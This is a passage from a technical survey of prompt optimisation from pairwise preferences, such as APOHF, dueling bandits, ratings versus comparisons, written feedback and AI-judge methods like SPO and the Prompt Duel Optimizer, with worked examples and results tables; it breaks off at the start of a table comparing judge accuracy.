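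Choosing pairs only for the information they provide can also work poorly. The algorithm in Saha's *Optimal Algorithms for Stochastic Contextual Preference Bandits* (2021) keeps the options that could still be the best and shows the pair with the greatest uncertainty. In simulations by Bengs and colleagues with 50 options, it did only slightly better than showing random pairs. Their method, which like APOHF pairs a promising option with its strongest competitor, did clearly better.

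### What the theory guarantees

In the theory behind the rule, regret is how much worse the displayed options are than the best one. Average regret is the best option's latent score minus the average of the two displayed options' scores. Weak regret subtracts only the higher of those two scores.

Bengs and colleagues assume that the latent score is linear, a weighted sum of the d numbers describing each option, as in the example above. They prove that the total average regret of their algorithm over T comparisons grows no faster than about d√T, ignoring logarithmic factors, and about √(dT) under a further condition on how varied the comparisons are. They also prove that, in the worst case, no algorithm's regret can grow more slowly than about √(dT), even for weak regret. If regret grows like √T, four times as many comparisons roughly double the total and halve the regret per comparison, so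 in the long run nearly all the options the user sees are good.

Unlike APOHF, the algorithm of Bengs and colleagues adds random noise when choosing the champion. They show that this noise can be as small as one likes, so the choice is practically greedy. The algorithm still doesn't get stuck, because it explores through its choice of challenger.

The guarantee supports the rule's design but gives little indication of how well it will work in an afternoon of comparisons. It applies only if the algorithm begins with more than d² comparisons of random pairs, which would be over 90,000 for an embedding of 300 numbers. The bonus also has to be large enough for the true score differences to stay within it. That requires the multiplier ν to increase with d, but APOHF sets it to 1 or 10.

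For the neural version, Lin and colleagues offer only an informal argument, which they describe as giving "high-level intuitions". They assume that the score is linear after all, and that the predicted difference between any two prompts is wrong by at most the bonus. From this they show that

(best score − champion's score) + (best score − challenger's score) ≤ 3 × the challenger's bonus

The best prompt was also available as a challenger. If APOHF chose a different one, that prompt's optimistic estimate was at least as high, so the best prompt can't be much better unless the challenger's uncertainty bonus is large. A bad pair must therefore be informative. Each informative pair reduces the remaining uncertainty, so bad pairs should become rarer.

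Lin and colleagues use neural tangent kernel theory to justify moving from a linear score to a neural network. The theory shows that very wide networks behave almost like linear functions of their gradients. APOHF's layers are only 32 units wide, and its loss is a simplified version of the one in the theory, so the argument makes the rule plausible but doesn't prove that APOHF works.

### Choosing a response instead of a prompt

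Lin and colleagues also describe a variant for cases where the prompt is fixed. A company running a chatbot, for example, can't rewrite its customers' questions, but it can generate many answers to each one and try to pick the best.

In this variant, the candidates are responses. Lin and colleagues had ChatGPT write 50 responses to each of ten questions. The network's input is an embedding of the question and response joined together, so it can learn that a numbered list suits one question and not another. The candidates change with each question, but the rules for choosing the champion and the challenger stay the same. What the network learns from one question can help with the next if the user's taste in responses is similar for both.

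For image generation, APOHF still searches over prompts, but its network takes as input an embedding of the image each prompt produced instead of the prompt's text. This probably helps because the user is judging the image. But APOHF needs an image from every candidate prompt before it can choose between them, so a pool of 200 prompts requires 200 images at the start.

### Limits of the design

Unlike GEPA, APOHF never writes a new prompt after the search begins, so more comparisons won't help if none of the 200 candidates produces the user's style. The user could start again with a new pool based on the winner, but Lin and colleagues don't include this step.

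The user also can't declare a tie. When two summaries are equally good, the user has to pick one at random, and the network learns from that pick as it would from any other. Many such picks would average out and correctly suggest that the scores are equal, but a single answer of "about the same" would have shown this immediately. Ties can be common, as they were for one pair of translation systems in the study by Song and colleagues.

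Each question also involves exactly two outputs, which Lin and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation. Ranking four summaries would settle six pairs at once. Saha's framework already lets the user pick a winner from a larger set, so the obstacle is mostly choosing which outputs to show together.

APOHF's most serious limit may be its assumption that a user's preferences are the same for every input and never change. It gives each prompt a single latent score, whether the report is about quarterly sales or a chemical spill, and weights early and late answers equally. But people often find out what they want by looking at options. If the user starts out preferring short summaries and later decides they leave out too much, the early answers will keep biasing the predictions in favour of short summaries.

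### What later methods changed

Researchers have since supplied some of the missing theory and relaxed several of these assumptions. Much of this work shares an author with APOHF, Zhongxiang Dai, who co-wrote the papers below on neural dueling bandits, delayed answers and changing requests.

*Neural Dueling Bandits* (Verma, Dai and colleagues, 2024) proves guarantees for essentially the same rule with a neural network. If the network is wide enough, its error in estimating the difference between any two scores stays within a known bound, and total regret grows more slowly than the number of comparisons. The regret result also requires that the options not be too varied in how the network represents them. Verma and colleagues expect their bounds to be worse than those for bandits with numeric scores, because comparisons are harder to learn from. They also give a version that chooses the challenger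 by drawing a random plausible score for each option instead of adding a bonus.

Both versions beat linear methods in experiments, but the experiments used artificial score functions with as few as five options, and networks with layers of only 50 units. The implementations also departed from the theory in much the same ways as APOHF does. The proofs therefore make the informal argument for APOHF more convincing, but they don't quite cover the algorithm that people would run.

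#### Answers that arrive late

APOHF waits for each answer before choosing the next pair. This works for one person at a screen, but not for a company that sends pairs to busy employees. The method in *Linear and Neural Dueling Bandits with Delayed Feedback* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) continues the search while answers are outstanding. It initially records a missing answer as a win for the challenger, then corrects for this by giving more weight to the champion's recorded wins. If the champion wins 60% of the time but only 80% of answers arrive, its recorded win rate is 48%, and dividing by 0.8 recovers the correct 60%.

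This gave lower regret than leaving out late answers or filling them in with the model's own predictions, averaged over 29 prompt tasks with 500 candidates each. It isn't obvious why leaving them out does so much worse, because the answers that arrive are still a fair sample if lateness has nothing to do with which output the person prefers. The method requires knowing in advance what share of answers will arrive. Wang and colleagues tested it with simulated answers.

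#### Tastes that depend on the request

Mao and colleagues drop the assumption that one prompt is best for everything. Their method, ID-TAP, chooses among 400 descriptions of a persona for the model to adopt, and it looks for the best one for each request using ten comparisons. It keeps APOHF's greedy champion but picks the challenger that minimises

(predicted gap to the champion)² / (expected information from the answer)

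ID-TAP estimates the information by working out how the ranking would change if the challenger won and if it lost, then averaging the two changes, weighting each by how likely that outcome is. It also reuses answers from earlier requests and gives more weight to those from similar requests. A user who had settled on a style for one sales report would therefore not start from nothing with the next.

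An AI judge preferred ID-TAP's final responses to ones written without a persona 83.6% of the time on average, compared with 78.9% for APOHF's selection rule. But the new formula for choosing the challenger seems to contribute little. When Mao and colleagues chose the challenger at random instead, a measure of similarity to the user's real writing fell from 0.783 to 0.778, from 0.664 to 0.644 and from 0.629 to 0.618 on three benchmarks. Choosing both prompts at random lowered the scores much further, to 0.615, 0.516 and 0.507. Keeping the champion in every pair therefore seems to matter far more than how the challenger is chosen. Mao and colleagues leave tests with real users for future work.

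#### Learning from other users

APOHF starts from nothing with each new user, even if people with similar tastes have used it before. Puech, Salakhutdinov and Bertsimas (2026), in *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users*, use earlier users' sessions to form a first guess about each new user's preferences. Their example is a maths tutor with six teaching styles. A student asks 24 questions and picks between two answers to each, and the method adjusts its guess during the session.

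For new students and topics, the method removed 44% to 48% of the avoidable regret from showing random pairs, a little over half of what a simple model could achieve if it knew each student's preferences from the start. The students were role-played by language models. Two of the authors judged 204 of the same comparisons. The simulated students agreed with one author 74% of the time and with the other 73%, slightly more often than the two authors agreed with each other (69.6%).

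Other methods also share comparisons between people. *FedPOB* (2025) has several agents learn prompts together, and reports better results than APOHF for every number of agents tested, again with simulated preferences. *Towards More Efficient, Robust, Instance-adaptive, and Generalizable Sequential Decision making* (2025) describes a dueling bandit that sorts users into groups as it learns. Sharing should help most when users' tastes fall into a few common patterns, and less for a user with unusual taste in summaries.

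#### Better questions and safer pairs

*Active Human Feedback Collection via Neural Contextual Dueling Bandits* (2025) selects the context of each comparison as well as the two options. In the summary example, the optimiser would also decide which report to summarise. This could save a lot of effort, because two prompts may produce nearly identical summaries of a simple report but very different summaries of a complicated one. For images, *Adaptive Prompt Elicitation for Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) chooses the questions expected to provide the most information about visual features that a person can interpret.

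Deb and colleagues try to spare users the annoyance of seeing two bad options. Their algorithms compare the better option in each pair with a trusted baseline, such as the user's existing prompt, and keep the running total from falling too far behind. When the total nears the limit, they show the baseline alongside an informative alternative, so the user gets something acceptable and the algorithm still learns. In simulations, the algorithms stayed within the limit in every round but learned somewhat more slowly. Deb and colleagues haven't tried the method on prompts, but it would suit a user who needs usable summaries during the search as well as after it.

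*T-POP* (2025) adjusts the model's choice of each next word instead of optimising the prompt. It guides these choices with a neural dueling bandit that learns one user's taste. This could capture aspects of style that no instruction describes, but it requires access to the model's internal word probabilities, so it doesn't work with black-box models.

The newer methods of Wang and colleagues, Mao and colleagues, and Puech and colleagues share several of APOHF's limits. They all choose from a fixed pool, show two outputs at a time and record only which one won.

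## The case for ratings, rankings and written feedback

A user who picks the better of two outputs usually knows more than the choice shows. They may know that the two were close in quality, that neither was usable, or that the rejected output would have been fine without its second paragraph. Critics of using comparisons alone think an optimiser that gets at most 150 answers needs this information.

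### What a single pick leaves out

A pick between two outputs has two possible answers, so it carries at most one bit of information. A rating from 1 to 5 can carry up to 2.3 bits, and a rating from 1 to 100 can carry up to 6.6. Noise reduces all these figures. If a user picks the better prompt's output 73% of the time, each pick carries only about 0.16 bits of information on which prompt is better.

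The loss is greatest when prompts are far apart in quality. Suppose prompts A, B and C have latent scores of 4, 3 and 0. Under the Bradley–Terry–Luce model, A beats B 73% of the time and B beats C 95% of the time. To measure both gaps with a standard error of 0.5, an optimiser needs about 20 comparisons of A with B and 90 of B with C. Now suppose the user rates each summary alone on a fine scale, and the ratings are as noisy as the impressions behind the comparisons. About 13 ratings of each prompt would measure the gaps equally well, so about 40 ratings would replace 110 comparisons. Most of the comparisons are needed to measure the gap between B and C, because B wins nearly every time and the size of the gap has to be estimated from its rare losses.

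Someone who favours comparisons can answer that the optimiser needs to know whether A is better than B, not how bad C is, and that comparisons do this almost as well as ratings. After 11 comparisons, A will be ahead 95% of the time. To match that, equally noisy ratings need about nine for each prompt. The user would read 22 summaries to compare and 18 to rate, but comparisons could easily make up that difference if some of the user's errors cancel out.

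Ranking several outputs at once recovers some of the lost information without a numeric scale. Four summaries have 24 possible orders, so ranking them can provide up to 4.6 bits, while two separate comparisons of the same four provide at most 2. However, the user has to keep all the outputs in mind, which seems fine for images or slogans but hard for anything a page long.

Picking the better of two summaries also doesn't let a user report that both are bad. One fix is to add a reference to the pool, such as a summary the user considers barely acceptable. A prompt whose summaries regularly lose to this reference isn't good enough, however many other prompts it beats. The trusted baseline of Deb and colleagues could serve as the reference.

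Another fix is to avoid such pairs. Nadagouda, Ahad and colleagues (2026), in *Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning*, argue that people answer unreliably when two items are nearly identical or have too little in common. In their model, each item has a distance from the user's ideal, and the noise grows with that distance. With the noise setting at 1, the user picks the closer item 61% of the time if the squared distances are 1 and 2, but only 52% of the time if they are 10 and 11. Their algorithm therefore chooses pairs that are a moderate distance apart, on either side of its best guess at the ideal. They prefer this to asking for ordered labels such as "poor" or "excellent", which give the algorithm more information but take more mental effort.

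### Noise against information

Anyone can turn ratings into comparisons by checking which number is higher, but nobody can turn comparisons back into ratings. *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (Shah, Parekh and colleagues, 2014) argues that ratings still aren't certain to be more informative. The data-processing inequality, a result from information theory, states that processing data can't add information to it. The paper says this doesn't apply here because people don't compare two things by scoring each one and subtracting, so their direct comparisons can be better than those worked out from their ratings.

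Shah and colleagues tested this with seven tasks on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small jobs for pay. Each task had 100 workers, who each earned 20 cents and got either the rating or the comparison version at random. The researchers then turned the ratings into comparisons and counted the errors in both. Taglines and search results have no correct answers, so for those tasks the error is the share of answers that disagreed with each other.

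| Task | Error when comparing | Error when rating | Median time comparing | Median time rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of product taglines | 29% | 31% | 251 s | 342 s |
| Area of circles | 6% | 18% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Number of spelling mistakes | 40% | 46% | 144 s | 525 s |
| Age of people in photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Distance between cities | 17% | 46% | 84 s | 305 s |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 31% | 66 s | 134 s |
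| Relevance of image search results | 22% | 27% | 105 s | 185 s |

Comparing led to fewer errors in every task, but the largest reductions came where workers otherwise had to give a number in an unfamiliar unit, such as the miles between two cities. For taglines, the task most like judging summaries, the difference was only two percentage points. The recorded times also make comparing look somewhat faster than it is, because the comparison version presented the questions in pairs and so probably needed fewer answers.

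Lower error per answer doesn't settle the matter, since each comparison still carries less information. Shah and colleagues work out the trade-off for d items and n judgements, spread evenly over the items or pairs. A rating is the item's quality plus normally distributed noise with a spread of σ_c. A comparison depends on the difference in quality plus noise with a spread of σ_o. With the best possible method, the worst-case squared error per item is

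- for ratings, σ_c² × d/n
- for comparisons, between 0.0008κ × σ_o² × d/n and (5/κ²) × σ_o² × d/n

Here κ = Φ(2B/σ_o) × (1 − Φ(2B/σ_o)), where Φ is the cumulative normal curve and B is the furthest any latent score can be from 0. κ gets smaller as the scores spread out, for the same reason that comparing B with C was uninformative in the example above.

The factor d/n appears in every expression and cancels out, so more prompts or a user willing to give more feedback doesn't change which format is better. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015), a later version of the analysis, confirms that the choice depends only on the two noise levels and the range of scores. Comparisons are better if their noise is low enough to make up for the information they lose.

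The bounds are too wide to show how noisy ratings must be before comparisons do better. If B equals σ_o, the bounds guarantee that comparisons do better only when ratings are about 100 times as noisy as comparisons. Even if the latent scores hardly differ, ratings would have to be about nine times as noisy. The real threshold is probably much lower, as the example of A against B suggests.

Shah and colleagues also combined the answers of five randomly chosen workers at a time to estimate the true values in three tasks. Using comparisons instead of ratings roughly halved the squared error for distances, from 0.330 to 0.168, and reduced it from 0.508 to 0.444 for piano notes. For spelling mistakes, where the two formats had similar error rates, comparisons (0.358) and ratings (0.350) were effectively tied, given how much the results varied between draws. Comparisons recovered the order of the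 items better in all three tasks, and order matters more than exact values when the goal is to find the best prompt.

They advise trying both formats on a few items with known answers and measuring the noise. The user with the summaries has no known answers, but could judge a few summaries twice in each format. That would at least show which format gives steadier results.

### What badly calibrated ratings can still do

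The previous section's strict and generous raters made the worse prompt look better. A common response is to discard the scores and keep only each rater's ranking of the outputs. Wang and Shah (2018), in *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9*, prove that this wastes information, even if we know nothing about how people use the scale.

In their basic case, two reviewers each score one of two items, assigned at random. Neither reviewer has seen both items, so there is no order to keep, and a method that uses only orders has to guess. Simply trusting the higher score doesn't reliably beat guessing, and neither does any other fixed rule. Wang and Shah's method instead trusts the higher score with a probability that rises with the gap between the scores:

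probability of trusting the higher score = (1 + w) / 2, where w = gap / (1 + gap)

In the earlier example with the strict and generous raters, let A be the better prompt. If the generous rater scores A, A gets 5 and B gets 2. A leads by 3, so the method picks A 87.5% of the time. If the strict rater scores A, A gets 3 and B gets 4. B leads by 1, so the method picks A only 25% of the time. Both assignments are equally likely, so the method picks A 56% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing.

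This works because both raters would score A above B if they saw both items. So when the worse item gets the higher score, the gap is always smaller than it would have been if the raters had swapped items. The proof holds for any scales on which better items get higher scores, including scales chosen to defeat the method. Wang and Shah extend it to many reviewers, where averages and medians can still fail, and to rankings of many items. Their ranking method orders items by people's comparisons first, and uses the scores only for neighbouring items whose order the comparisons leave open.

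The result is correct but has little bearing on which kind of feedback an optimiser should collect. In the basic case, the scores are only shown to be better than no information. If each reviewer had compared both items, a single answer would always have been right under the same noise-free assumptions. The method also loses a lot of accuracy when the reviewers' scales are well calibrated. In one simulation with perfectly calibrated reviewers, it made about 25% fewer errors than guessing, while trusting the higher score would have made none. The reduction fell to about 9% when one reviewer was biased.

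The proof also requires each person's scores to follow the same order as their comparisons. Wang and Shah are considering peer review and laboratory tests, and say this may not hold for quick online tasks, where people spend little time on each answer and often find comparing easier. A five-point scale is also a problem because two summaries of different quality can get the same score.

### Both formats on the same outputs

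In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) tested whether ratings and comparisons put responses in the same order. They collected ratings from 1 to 7 and separate comparisons for the same responses from Alpaca-7B, a small early chat model. Ratings and comparisons gave different results for about 60% of the 500 pairs that people judged.

Most of that disagreement was mild, with one format giving a tie and the other a winner (45% of all pairs). The formats picked opposite winners in only 14% of pairs, and the same winner in 27%. Much of the disagreement is probably ordinary noise, since even when everyone used comparisons, people agreed with the majority of three others only 63% of the time, counting a tie against a winner as half an agreement. Ratings produced ties in 41% of pairs and comparisons in 31%, which supports the complaint that rating scales are too coarse.

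The format's effect on testing is more worrying. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on an AI's ratings and another on its comparisons, and used each to choose the best of 64 responses. When people compared the chosen responses with those of a reference model, the comparison-trained model raised the win rate by 11.2 points and the rating-trained model by 5.3. When people rated the responses instead, the comparison-trained model raised it by 4.3 points and the rating-trained model by 5.0. A study that tests its prompts only with comparisons may therefore favour optimisers that learn from comparisons.

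In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) found much closer agreement. Their annotators rated two responses to the same request on five-point scales, then chose the better one and marked it as slightly better, better or much better. They could also mark both as invalid, and they wrote down their reasons. The average preference correlated at 0.90 with the difference in helpfulness ratings. The same people gave the ratings and preferences in one sitting, which probably raised the correlation, and averaging several annotators removed much of the noise.

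Even so, the comparisons captured preferences that the ratings missed. When two responses had the same helpfulness rating, annotators still consistently preferred one of them 45.5% of the time. An optimiser would face such ties late in a search, when all the remaining prompts would get a 4.

Wang, Bukharin and colleagues then trained reward models on each kind of answer and tested them on RewardBench, which measures how often a model picks the better of two responses.

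| What the reward model learned from | RewardBench score |
|---|---|
| Helpfulness ratings | 93.0 |
| Comparisons without strength | 91.5 |
| Comparisons weighted by strength | 92.7 |
| Ratings first, then comparisons weighted by strength | 93.7 |

Ratings beat plain comparisons by 1.5 points, but weighting each comparison by the strength of the preference closed most of that gap. Using both formats worked best. These models learned from thousands of pairs, each judged by several people, so the scores can't show which format would suit one user giving 50 answers. They suggest that plain comparisons lose useful information about how strong a preference is.

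### When preferences go round in a circle

One person's preferences can form a cycle, just as a group's can. Suppose summary A has 600 words, B has 450 and C has 300. The user prefers A to B and B to C, because each time the extra detail is worth a few more lines. But A looks far too long next to C, so the user prefers C to A.

Suppose each of these preferences holds 70% of the time. If the optimiser has compared only A with B and B with C, the Bradley–Terry–Luce model predicts that A will beat C 84% of the time. The true figure is 30%. Once the optimiser has compared all three pairs equally often, the best-fitting scores are equal, and the model predicts 50% for every pair. If the optimiser has compared some pairs more than others, the prompt it recommends may depend mostly on which pairs it compared most often.

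In *Preference is More than Comparisons*, Wang, Sun and Li (2026) therefore do not use a latent score. Their method keeps a separate win rate for every pair, with a range of uncertainty around it. This allows cycles, but 200 prompts make 19,900 pairs. They acknowledge that dueling bandits are inefficient when there are few answers, so the method also counts results from similar pairs, with a weight between 0 and 1 that comes from the user or a language model. These borrowed results can also do harm. For a pair with four direct comparisons, a borrowed result reduces the uncertainty only if its weight is above 0.47.

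The method did well against existing algorithms on sushi preferences, cars and chatbot responses. But its theory still assumes that one option beats each of the others more than half the time, so it doesn't cover a cycle at the top, like the one with A, B and C.

Ratings don't solve this either. If a user gives each summary one number, the ratings can't express a cycle, so they produce a consistent order even if the user would contradict it in direct comparisons. A record of comparisons at least makes it possible to notice the cycle.

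### Strength, ties and response time

The simplest way to add strength is to ask for it, as Wang, Bukharin and colleagues did. Their successful version multiplies the loss for each comparison by its strength m, which is 1, 2 or 3:

loss = −m × log σ(score of the winner − score of the loser)

APOHF could use the same change, since its loss already has this form apart from m. A "much better" judgement would then count three times as much as a "slightly better" one. However, another version, which required the winner's score to exceed the loser's by a margin of m, did no better than ignoring preference strength.

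Supporters of comparisons object that a strength scale is itself a rating scale, so one person's "better" is another's "much better". The raw answers collected by Wang, Bukharin and colleagues support this to some extent. Annotators' agreement on direction and strength was only 0.489, where 1 is perfect. It rose to 0.843 after the researchers kept the three most similar answers for each pair and dropped the pairs where even those differed widely, but a single user has no other annotators' answers to average with.

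They also didn't allow ties, so annotators had to choose. That makes sense if small differences are real, as the 45.5% figure suggests many are, but less so when two prompts are equally good. The standard loss can't learn from ties anyway, so Bansal and colleagues removed them before training. "Neither is valid" could be a more useful answer than a tie, because an optimiser could respond by generating new candidates.

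Response time could reveal how strong a preference is without an extra question. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) uses a model from psychology in which evidence for one option or the other builds up randomly until it reaches a threshold. A stronger preference makes the evidence build up faster, which leads to a quicker answer. If the optimiser ignores response times, the model reduces to Bradley–Terry–Luce.

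Response times help most when one option is strongly preferred, because choices then reveal little about the size of the preference. In the model, an option with a latent score 4 points higher wins 98% of the time, and one 8 points higher wins practically always. Telling these gaps apart from choices alone would take a great many comparisons, but the average decision takes about half as long with the larger gap. Response times can also show whether a majority with weak preferences is outvoting a minority with strong ones, which choices alone can't.

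Echenique and colleagues tested their method on simulated data and on people's choices between rewards at different times, not on AI outputs. If users compared two long summaries, they would spend most of the response time reading, and a quick answer might mean that they were tired or had read only the first paragraph. The method therefore seems better suited to images or short replies. It also assumes that everyone needs the same amount of evidence before deciding.

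### Feedback in words

A comment such as "too stiff in the opening" identifies what was wrong with the losing summary, which none of these additions does. GEPA already accepts comments like this.

*PRompt Optimization in Multi-Step Tasks (PROMST)*, by Chen, Arkin and colleagues (2024), provides early evidence that such explanations help. PROMST optimises prompts for AI agents that carry out multi-step tasks, such as moving boxes around a grid. When an agent fails, a program selects a message that a person wrote in advance, for example that the agent is repeating itself or that its move caused a collision. One language model summarises ten of these messages, and another uses the summary to write new prompts.

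Across ten tasks with GPT-4, the agents completed an average of 69% of the steps with PROMST's prompts, 61% with the best competing method's prompts and 51% with the original human prompts. Chen, Arkin and colleagues also removed the human-written messages on four tasks, and the scores fell on all four. Rewording the messages made little difference, but leaving out the agent's faulty response lowered the score on one task from 0.90 to 0.73.

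In PROMST, however, nobody reads any outputs during the search. The person writes the rules beforehand, usually two to four new ones per task, and PROMST still chooses prompts by a numeric score. A program can detect a collision but not that a summary is "flat". PROMST is therefore good evidence that explaining errors helps, but hardly any evidence about a user's taste.

*Promptimizer* (Wang, Yurechko and Zhang, 2025) helps people write prompts that filter social media comments according to their own idea of a category such as "political hate speech". The user starts with a short description and labels 20 comments as ones to catch or not. The user can then choose one of the filter's mistakes and explain it, or review a language model's summaries of patterns in the mistakes. The tool suggests specific changes to the filter's rules, and the user picks one.

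Sixteen people tried Promptimizer and also saw the results of an automatic optimiser that learned only from their labels. All 16 preferred Promptimizer for improving their filters, and they thought it worked better. But on 100 further comments that each of them had labelled, its accuracy was only slightly higher, at 63.8% compared with 63.0% for the automatic optimiser. Wang, Yurechko and Zhang suggest that participants may have fixed the mistakes they cared about most, but they can't rule out that people preferred Promptimizer because they had put work into it. Participants also found the process fairly demanding.

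Someone who favours comparisons could reasonably reply that written feedback took more effort and gave people more control, but didn't measurably improve the filters. The study didn't test comparisons, though, and participants used their control in ways that picking a preferred option doesn't allow. Some chose to catch fewer comments to avoid false alarms. One changed earlier labels after realising they were wrong, whereas APOHF would have kept learning from the mistakes.

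Wang, Yurechko and Zhang designed the tool around the idea that people start with a vague intuition that they can apply to examples but can't describe, and become more specific as they see mistakes. The user who can't define "plain, but not flat" may be able to define it after seeing 30 summaries. An optimiser could begin with comparisons and offer a text box later.

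## The case for letting an AI judge make the comparisons

Ratings, picks and comments all take a person's time, and a company with 40 prompts to tune may not want to spend an afternoon on each. In *LLM Prompt Duel Optimizer*, Wu, Verma and colleagues (2025) call human comparisons "impractical at scale" and have an AI judge make them instead. Like Lin and colleagues, they treat the choice of a prompt as a dueling bandit problem.

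The experiments did not measure how long human comparisons take, but one run has 30 rounds of 25 comparisons, or 750 in total. At a minute each, these would take a person more than 12 hours. With an AI judge, ten rounds took an average of 3 to 4.5 minutes, depending on the task.

The argument for an AI judge is that it costs less than human feedback. Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) also use an AI judge in *Self-Supervised Prompt Optimization*, though they accept that human feedback gives the most thorough evaluation. An AI judge is good enough if it agrees with the user often enough and its mistakes average out over many comparisons.

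### Two prompts at a time

Self-Supervised Prompt Optimization (SPO) is the simplest of these methods. It needs a starting prompt, a written statement of the requirements and three sample questions without answers. In each round, a language model reads the current best prompt and the three outputs it produced, looks for weaknesses and writes a new prompt. The new prompt then produces outputs for the same questions. An AI judge picks the set of outputs that better meets the requirements. It does this four times with the order shuffled, because AI judges can favour an output for its position. SPO keeps the new prompt as the current best if it wins and discards it otherwise.

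A round takes eight calls to language models: one to write the prompt, three to run it and four to judge. Ten rounds take 80 calls. In one run on a task about following directions, the judge accepted five of the ten new prompts.

Xiang and colleagues tested SPO on five benchmarks with known answers, though SPO did not use those answers. Its prompts scored 66.9 on average, compared with 61.6 for a basic prompt, 66.6 for OPRO and 64.8 for APE. SPO cost $0.15 per benchmark, OPRO $4.51 and APE $9.07. The 0.3-point lead over OPRO means very little, so the main finding is that SPO did about as well as OPRO for roughly 3% of the price. Much of the saving probably comes from SPO using only three questions, while OPRO and APE scored every candidate on a whole training set.

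SPO also improved outputs for writing, role play and humanities questions, according to GPT-4o, but no person checked that judgement. These experiments used GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which newer models have since replaced.

SPO's weakness is that one wrong verdict can permanently remove a good prompt. If the judge correctly prefers an excellent prompt to each worse challenger 90% of the time, that prompt has a 35% chance of surviving ten challenges (0.9¹⁰). Xiang and colleagues argue that the judge's biases don't affect the overall trend, because each verdict only guides the next round. I think this is too optimistic, because the next round starts from whichever prompt won. Wu and colleagues make a similar criticism, and their method keeps a record of past results instead.

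### What counts as the best prompt

The Prompt Duel Optimizer (PDO) (Wu et al., revised July 2026) records how often each prompt has beaten each of the others. Unlike APOHF, it doesn't assume that a latent score underlies the results, so it needs another definition of the best prompt.

PDO first looks for a Condorcet winner, a prompt that would beat each of the others more than half the time. If there isn't one, as with the three pizza toppings, it looks for a Copeland winner, a prompt that beats the most others. There is always at least one Copeland winner. Each pizza topping beats exactly one other, so all three are Copeland winners. If there is a Condorcet winner, it is also the only Copeland winner.

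Both definitions ignore the margin of each win. Wu and Liu (2016), in *Double Thompson Sampling for Dueling Bandits*, give an extreme example. Suppose prompt X beats every other prompt 50.1% of the time, while prompt Y loses narrowly to X but beats all the rest every time. X is the Condorcet winner, though most users would surely be happier with Y. Wu and Liu acknowledge that another definition may suit this case better. The average win rate would favour Y, but PDO uses it only to break ties.

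### Choosing pairs by Double Thompson Sampling

PDO uses Double Thompson Sampling, an algorithm that Wu and Liu designed for dueling bandits in general, to choose which prompts to compare. Thompson sampling draws a random value for an unknown quantity from its plausible range, then treats that value as true. A prompt with few results has a wide range, so the algorithm sometimes draws a high value for it and compares it again. The algorithm is "double" because it makes separate draws for the two prompts in each pair.

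For example, suppose an AI judge is comparing the four summary prompts from earlier: A ("Summarise this report"), B ("Summarise this report in plain English"), C ("Explain this report to a friend") and D ("Retell this report as a story"). After six rounds, the judge has compared each pair once, on 25 reports. The table shows how many times the prompt in each row beat the prompt in each column.

| | Against A | Against B | Against C | Against D |
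|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 8 | 7 | 16 |
| B | 17 | – | 13 | 21 |
| C | 18 | 12 | – | 22 |
| D | 9 | 4 | 3 | – |

B is in the lead, because it has beaten all three others, though it beat C by only 13 to 12.

PDO begins round 7 by ruling out prompts that are unlikely to be the best. It adds a margin to each win rate to get an optimistic estimate, and subtracts the same margin to get a pessimistic one:

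margin = √(α ln t / N)

Here t is the round, N is the number of times the pair has met, and α is a setting that Wu and colleagues fix at 1.2. With t = 7 and N = 25, the margin is 0.31. D has won 16% of its comparisons with B, so its optimistic estimate against B is 0.47. Against C it is 0.43. Even on these optimistic estimates, D beats only A. The other three could each still beat all their rivals, so they remain candidates.

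PDO then draws a plausible win rate for every pair. For a prompt with w wins and l losses against another, it draws from a Beta(w + 1, l + 1) distribution, which is centred close to the observed win rate and narrows as results accumulate. For C against B, the draw exceeds 0.5 about 42% of the time. Suppose it does, and the other draws agree with the table. C then beats the other three prompts in the draws and becomes the first prompt in the pair.

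To find C's opponent, PDO leaves out any prompt that C beats even on the pessimistic estimate. That excludes D, since 0.88 − 0.31 is 0.57, which is above 0.5. PDO makes new draws for A and B and gets a 0.33 chance that A beats C and a 0.55 chance that B does, so it picks B.

The language model now summarises 25 more reports with prompts B and C, and the judge prefers C's summary 16 times. That brings the total to 28 wins for C and 22 for B. C now leads, having beaten all three other prompts, so the extra comparisons went to the pair that decided which prompt was best.

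Wu and Liu prove that regret, measured by how many other options each displayed option beats, grows no faster than K² log T for K options and T comparisons. The bound grows very slowly with T, but K² is 400 for a pool of 20 prompts, so the bound guarantees little for a run of 750 comparisons.

### Rewriting the leaders

Choosing pairs well can't help if the pool contains no good prompts. At rounds 10 and 20, PDO drops the ten lowest-ranked prompts and has a language model write ten new ones based on the top three. The model might change the tone, reword an instruction or add made-up examples. Wu and colleagues compared runs with and without this rewriting on 16 tasks, and rewriting significantly improved accuracy on eight. On a logic task called Web of Lies, accuracy rose from 91.9% to 97.9%.

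PDO needs many more judgements than APOHF, which makes human comparisons impractical for it. It needs more partly because it uses no embeddings, so it can't use C's 22 wins over D to predict how C would do against B, or against a new prompt worded much like D. APOHF needed at most 150 answers, which one person could give for one important prompt.

### How well the Prompt Duel Optimizer works

Wu and colleagues tested PDO on 16 multiple-choice tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning problems. Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model, wrote the prompts, answered the questions and judged the answers. On 13 of the 16 tasks, PDO had higher average accuracy than SPO, two standard prompts that ask for step-by-step reasoning or a plan, and no prompt at all. None of these methods used the tasks' correct answers.

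Some of the gains were large. On a task that involves tracking seven objects as people swap them, PDO reached 64.1% and the next best method 54.3%. But several of the 13 leads were smaller than the variation between runs. On two of the three tasks where PDO didn't come first, its chosen prompt did worse than no prompt at all, which a user without correct answers would have no way to notice. The chosen prompt scored 71.1% against 73.9% with no prompt on a logic task, and 68.1% against 69.8% on spotting translation errors.

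The remaining task, Geometric, asks what shape a piece of drawing code produces. PDO scored 59.8% there and SPO 65.0%. The pool contained better prompts, because when Wu and colleagues picked from the same candidates using correct answers, accuracy was 71.2%. The judge had failed to recognise them. When two prompts gave different answers, these judges picked the better one this often:

| Task | Llama 3.3 70B as judge | Claude 4.5 Sonnet as judge |
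|---|---|---|
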